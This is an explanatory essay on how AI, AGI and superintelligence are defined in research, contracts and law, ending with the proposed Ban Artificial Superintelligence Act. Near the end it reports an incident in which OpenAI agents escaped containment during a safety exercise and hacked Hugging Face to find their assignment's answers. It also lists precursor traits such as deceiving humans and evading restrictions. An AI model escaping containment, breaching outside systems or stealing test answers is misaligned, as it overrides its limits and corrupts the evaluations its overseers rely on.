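OpenAI wants to use the measure for safety. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Under Pachocki's version, companies would base the limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross any limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

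In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his clearest example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower on the index (137 against 149).

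His second objection is that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. A company near a limit would be tempted to do this to get a worse score, although companies usually want a better one. The third is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers from OpenAI and Anthropic aren't comparable, although the trends are.

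Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some independent evidence on how much a limit on perplexity would achieve. It studied reasoning models with published parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, since companies facing a limit would try harder to improve in other ways. The result supports Kaplan's first objection, but halving the speed would still be a large effect. Kaplan himself wants to keep loss as one of several measures, alongside others such as how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

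### Has AGI arrived?

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the measure used. Aguilera Briones applies several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Definition based on | Is the claim correct? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | It can be | The systems do better on many tasks, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
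| Economic output | Undecided | It needs evidence that machines can replace workers broadly |
| DeepMind's levels | No | Language models were only "emerging" |
| Psychometric profile | No | The systems lacked abilities such as long-term memory storage |
| Efficiency of learning | No | The best entry in a 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% |

The claim sounds persuasive because comparing a system with "a well-educated adult" can mean either that it beats such an adult at each task on a list or that it matches the adult in every major ability. The conclusion sounds like the second meaning, though the evidence was for the first.

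Aguilera Briones scored everything alone, invented the wording of the claim, and used evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence in the last row was weak even then, because the contest's winning entry was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its result is poor evidence of what the leading systems could do. The difference between the two readings of "a well-educated adult" doesn't depend on any of these scores.

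The best-known argument that AGI is here appeared in *Nature* in early 2026. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue, much as Turing did, that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should treat machines the same way. They say language models now do more than we require of any individual person. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by arguing that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. They also reject the idea behind Chollet's measure, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who reached the same strength in one year.

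The chess example shows that slow learning doesn't reduce a skill once someone has it. It is less convincing about general intelligence, which people value largely because it helps with new tasks. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out another weakness. When critics mention tasks that need a body, the four call that requirement biased towards humans, but they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which is also biased towards humans.

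Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, replies in the same discussion that good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model than in a person, because engineers built the model to produce them. This is a fair point about answers that could have come from the model's training text, but it applies less to the 3-SAT algorithm or the attack on lattices, which nobody had written down.

The better argument that AGI has not arrived is that current systems still have large gaps. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". David Duffy, commenting on the same post, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Most people would probably agree that a patient with the syndrome still has general intelligence,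 but the patient would fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues set and would struggle in most jobs.

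## Which definitions do researchers, laws and contracts use, and what follows?

For several years, a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights to use only the technology that came before AGI. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, using the economic standard in its charter. Neither company published a test for this.

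Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. Here OpenAI wrote the definition, would certify the result, and could then stop sharing its best technology with Microsoft. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but Microsoft had little protection if the two companies disagreed. The $100 billion profit threshold they reportedly considered would at least have been easier to check.

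The companies have since announced two revisions.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts agrees | How long OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and how long Microsoft can use its confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for payments or for rights to models and products | The payments run until 2030, up to a cap, and the rights until 2032 |

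The companies first made the definition of AGI matter less, then replaced it with dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can apply. Lawmakers can seldom do the same, because people who never negotiated an AI law must be able to tell from it which of their systems it covers.

### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues compared researchers' definitions with those in policy documents, using the grid of human and rational standards. In their first survey, 98 AI researchers said whether they would call six technologies AI. Most said yes to the voice assistant Siri (93%), automated licence plate readers (80%) and software that compares a suspect's picture with jail photographs (74%). Few said yes to infrared cameras (11%), and none to binoculars. They were most divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum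 cleaner, which 60% called AI.

The researchers could also write their own definition, but only 18 did. Krafft and colleagues judged that 13 of these (72%) used a rational standard. This is weak evidence, since so small a sample is compatible with a true share anywhere from just under half to about 90%. The categories are also hard to apply. The two people who sorted the definitions agreed on only 56% of them at first and settled the rest by discussion. The paper's example of a "rational thought" definition, Google's "AI is computer programming that learns and adapts", contains no standard of correct reasoning.

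A second survey avoided the sorting problem by asking 86 researchers to choose. About two thirds preferred the rational options, both as an example definition (65%) and as the most important characteristic of AI (66%). This is better evidence, although the participants were volunteers from mailing lists. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with people reached through social media and their own contacts, and again found a preference for rational definitions.

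Definitions in policy documents, by contrast, mostly compared AI with people. Of 40 documents that governments, companies and other organisations published between 2017 and 2019, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. One document, from New York University's AI Now Institute, listed all four definitions in the grid.

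To check their sorting, Krafft and colleagues counted the definitions that contain the word "human", and found it in 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. This check is crude, because a definition can contain the word without comparing machines with people. For example, the definition they recommend to policymakers, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses it only in the phrase "human-defined objectives".

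The surveys, in which about a third of researchers preferred a human standard, are probably a better guide to opinion in the field than an earlier count by Latanya Sweeney. In 2003 she classified 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and put 987 of them under rational thought or behaviour. Russell and Norvig were writing about rational agents, so they had reason to cite work of that kind.

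Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would draw lawmakers' attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. They had seen this in Seattle, where city employees did not count licence plate readers as AI. Human-like definitions still draw attention away from such systems, but they no longer describe only hypothetical machines, because people now talk every day to deployed systems that fit them very well.

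### The legal definitions

The United States Congress adopted a mixture. Under section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, AI includes anything that fits one of five descriptions:

1. A system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves with data.
2. A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
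3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", including cognitive architectures and neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

This definition names three of the grid's four boxes and leaves out thinking rationally. It also classes neural networks as humanlike, which is odd for AlphaGo Zero, since it learned without any human games. The misclassification does no harm, because a system needs to meet only one of the five descriptions, but that rule also makes the definition as broad as all five combined. The White House budget office used the definition again in its April 2025 instructions to federal agencies on AI. Congress had put a second definition, with wording close to the OECD's,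 into a 2020 law on AI research.

The OECD's 2019 definition describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting its surroundings, to meet objectives set by people. The OECD revised this definition in November 2023. The objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", which suits a chatbot that learned some of its aims from raters' choices. The outputs now include "content", because an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The system must also now infer from its input how to generate its outputs.

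Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. It adds that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a model that stops learning before release still counts. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Neither definition requires a machine to resemble a person or do its job well, so even a very inaccurate classifier is an AI system if it infers how to produce its outputs.

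The European Commission published guidelines on the EU AI Act's definition of AI in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the definition. They exclude basic data processing, very simple predictions (such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average) and some traditional problem-solving methods. One excluded example is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without having learned from data. Stockfish was roughly such a program until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to score positions. On this reading, Stockfish was not AI before then, although it had played better than any human for years.

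### A thermostat, a benefits calculator and a language model

Three systems show how much the wording of a definition matters: a thermostat that turns on the heating below a set temperature, a benefits calculator that applies rules officials have written, such as "if weekly income is under this limit, pay this amount", and a large language model.

| | Section 238(g) | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
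| Thermostat | Yes, if read literally | Yes, if read literally | No |
| Benefits calculator | Arguable | Yes | Probably not |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat works without supervision in unpredictable weather, which is all the first American description requires. It also makes decisions that affect a real environment, to meet an objective set by a person, so it fits the OECD's 2019 wording. Krafft and colleagues liked that wording because it was broad enough to cover licence plate readers, but they didn't discuss how much else it would cover. The thermostat fails the European test because it infers nothing. A thermostat that inferred a heating schedule from a household's habits might pass.

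The calculator is harder to classify. Deciding on a claim used to take a trained official, so it could count as a cognitive task under section 238(g), but the budget office's instructions exclude systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules. The European Act has a similar exclusion, but the Commission's guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and MYCIN, one such system, ran on rules that people had written. The difference seems to be that MYCIN had a general procedure for chaining its rules together, whereas an ordinary calculator follows steps that a programmer has laid out. If a programmer rebuilt the calculator in MYCIN's style, it might count as AI even if every payment stayed the same.

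Whether a program falls under the Act also depends on how its rules were produced. CORELS derived its short list of rules for predicting re-arrest from data, and the Commission counts deriving a model from data as inference. If a judge had written the same rules from experience, the program applying them would probably fall outside the Act, even though it would make the same predictions.

A language model is easy to classify as AI because it is a neural network that learned from data and infers what to write from the text it has received.

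### What a badly placed line costs

Whether the calculator counts as AI determines whether the European Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to it. The Act treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and the provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

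An overly broad definition would make a small council document its spreadsheet as if it were a neural network. Inspectors would also have to check thousands of harmless programs, which would leave them less time for programs that could do harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the opposite danger, that a legal definition can be too narrow to cover a harmful system. Starting in 2015, the government estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income from tax records by 26, then used the result to look for overpaid benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people this way. People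 had chosen the faulty calculation, and it required no machine learning, so a law limited to systems that infer would not have covered it.

A narrow definition can also fail because the people it regulates decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces discretionary hiring decisions. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit used no such tool, ignored the law, or decided that its managers still had enough discretion for the law not to apply.

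Canada's rules for federal agencies avoid part of the problem by covering any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. They list rule-based systems alongside neural networks. The calculator is therefore covered because of what it is used for. This approach works for decisions about benefits, but it would be little help to lawmakers worried about what a system could do, whoever uses it.

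### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have that worry. On 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would prohibit a kind of system defined by its abilities. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

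An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have banned much of what other people call AGI. The later wording is narrower but still doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. As Aguilera Briones points out about definitions of this type, whether a system qualifies depends on which humans and tasks are chosen, and on what help and effort the comparison allows. A system could outperform the typical adult at most written tasks and still fall far short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

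The word "superintelligence" has become less precise. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said that week he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The US standards agency, NIST, has since titled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguishes the two terms in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserving "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and classing chess engines and spam filters as AI. Some current agents would arguably meet his definition. These different uses wouldn't change the bill's effect, since a court would use the definition in the law, but they make public argument about a "superintelligence ban"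 easy to misunderstand.

Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The European Act uses nearly the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so LLaMa-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, needed

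6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

A model from 2024 therefore already exceeds the threshold. The threshold doesn't refer to people or rationality, and a company can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it. But it is based on the number of operations used to train a model, and better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

### Precursor traits

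Waiting to test a superintelligent system until it exists would be unsafe, so the bill also covers warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits.

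Supporters say that voluntary restraint has failed. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue, and Casar says that no other industry gets to set rules based on its own tolerance for risk. Their announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment (described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Some people who build these systems agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (quoted in Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

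ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes the ban because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence and praised them for pushing Congress to act, but wanted "a more measured approach". Reason objects to the definition. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, these models already have two of the listed traits, and the bill would outlaw them now.

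Reason is right about this, as long as the sponsors describe current models correctly. The bill could make every leading model illegal while leaving spam filters legal, so Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI doesn't answer Reason's point. Read literally, the trait of deceiving humans might cover even more, including a poker program that bluffs or GPT-4.5 playing an introverted 19-year-old in a Turing test, though a court might limit it to deception that could plausibly lead to superintelligence.

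Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is less persuasive, because laws against possessing explosives do the same. Sanders and Casar compare their bill's maximum sentence of 20 years with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. However, a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it, when possessing it is already an offence, whereas people can usually tell whether they own explosives. Reason also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

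The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. In November, Casar said the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Asked how that would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. The nearest substitute is the trait about AI research. Also in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, and a company facing prosecution would certainly dispute it.
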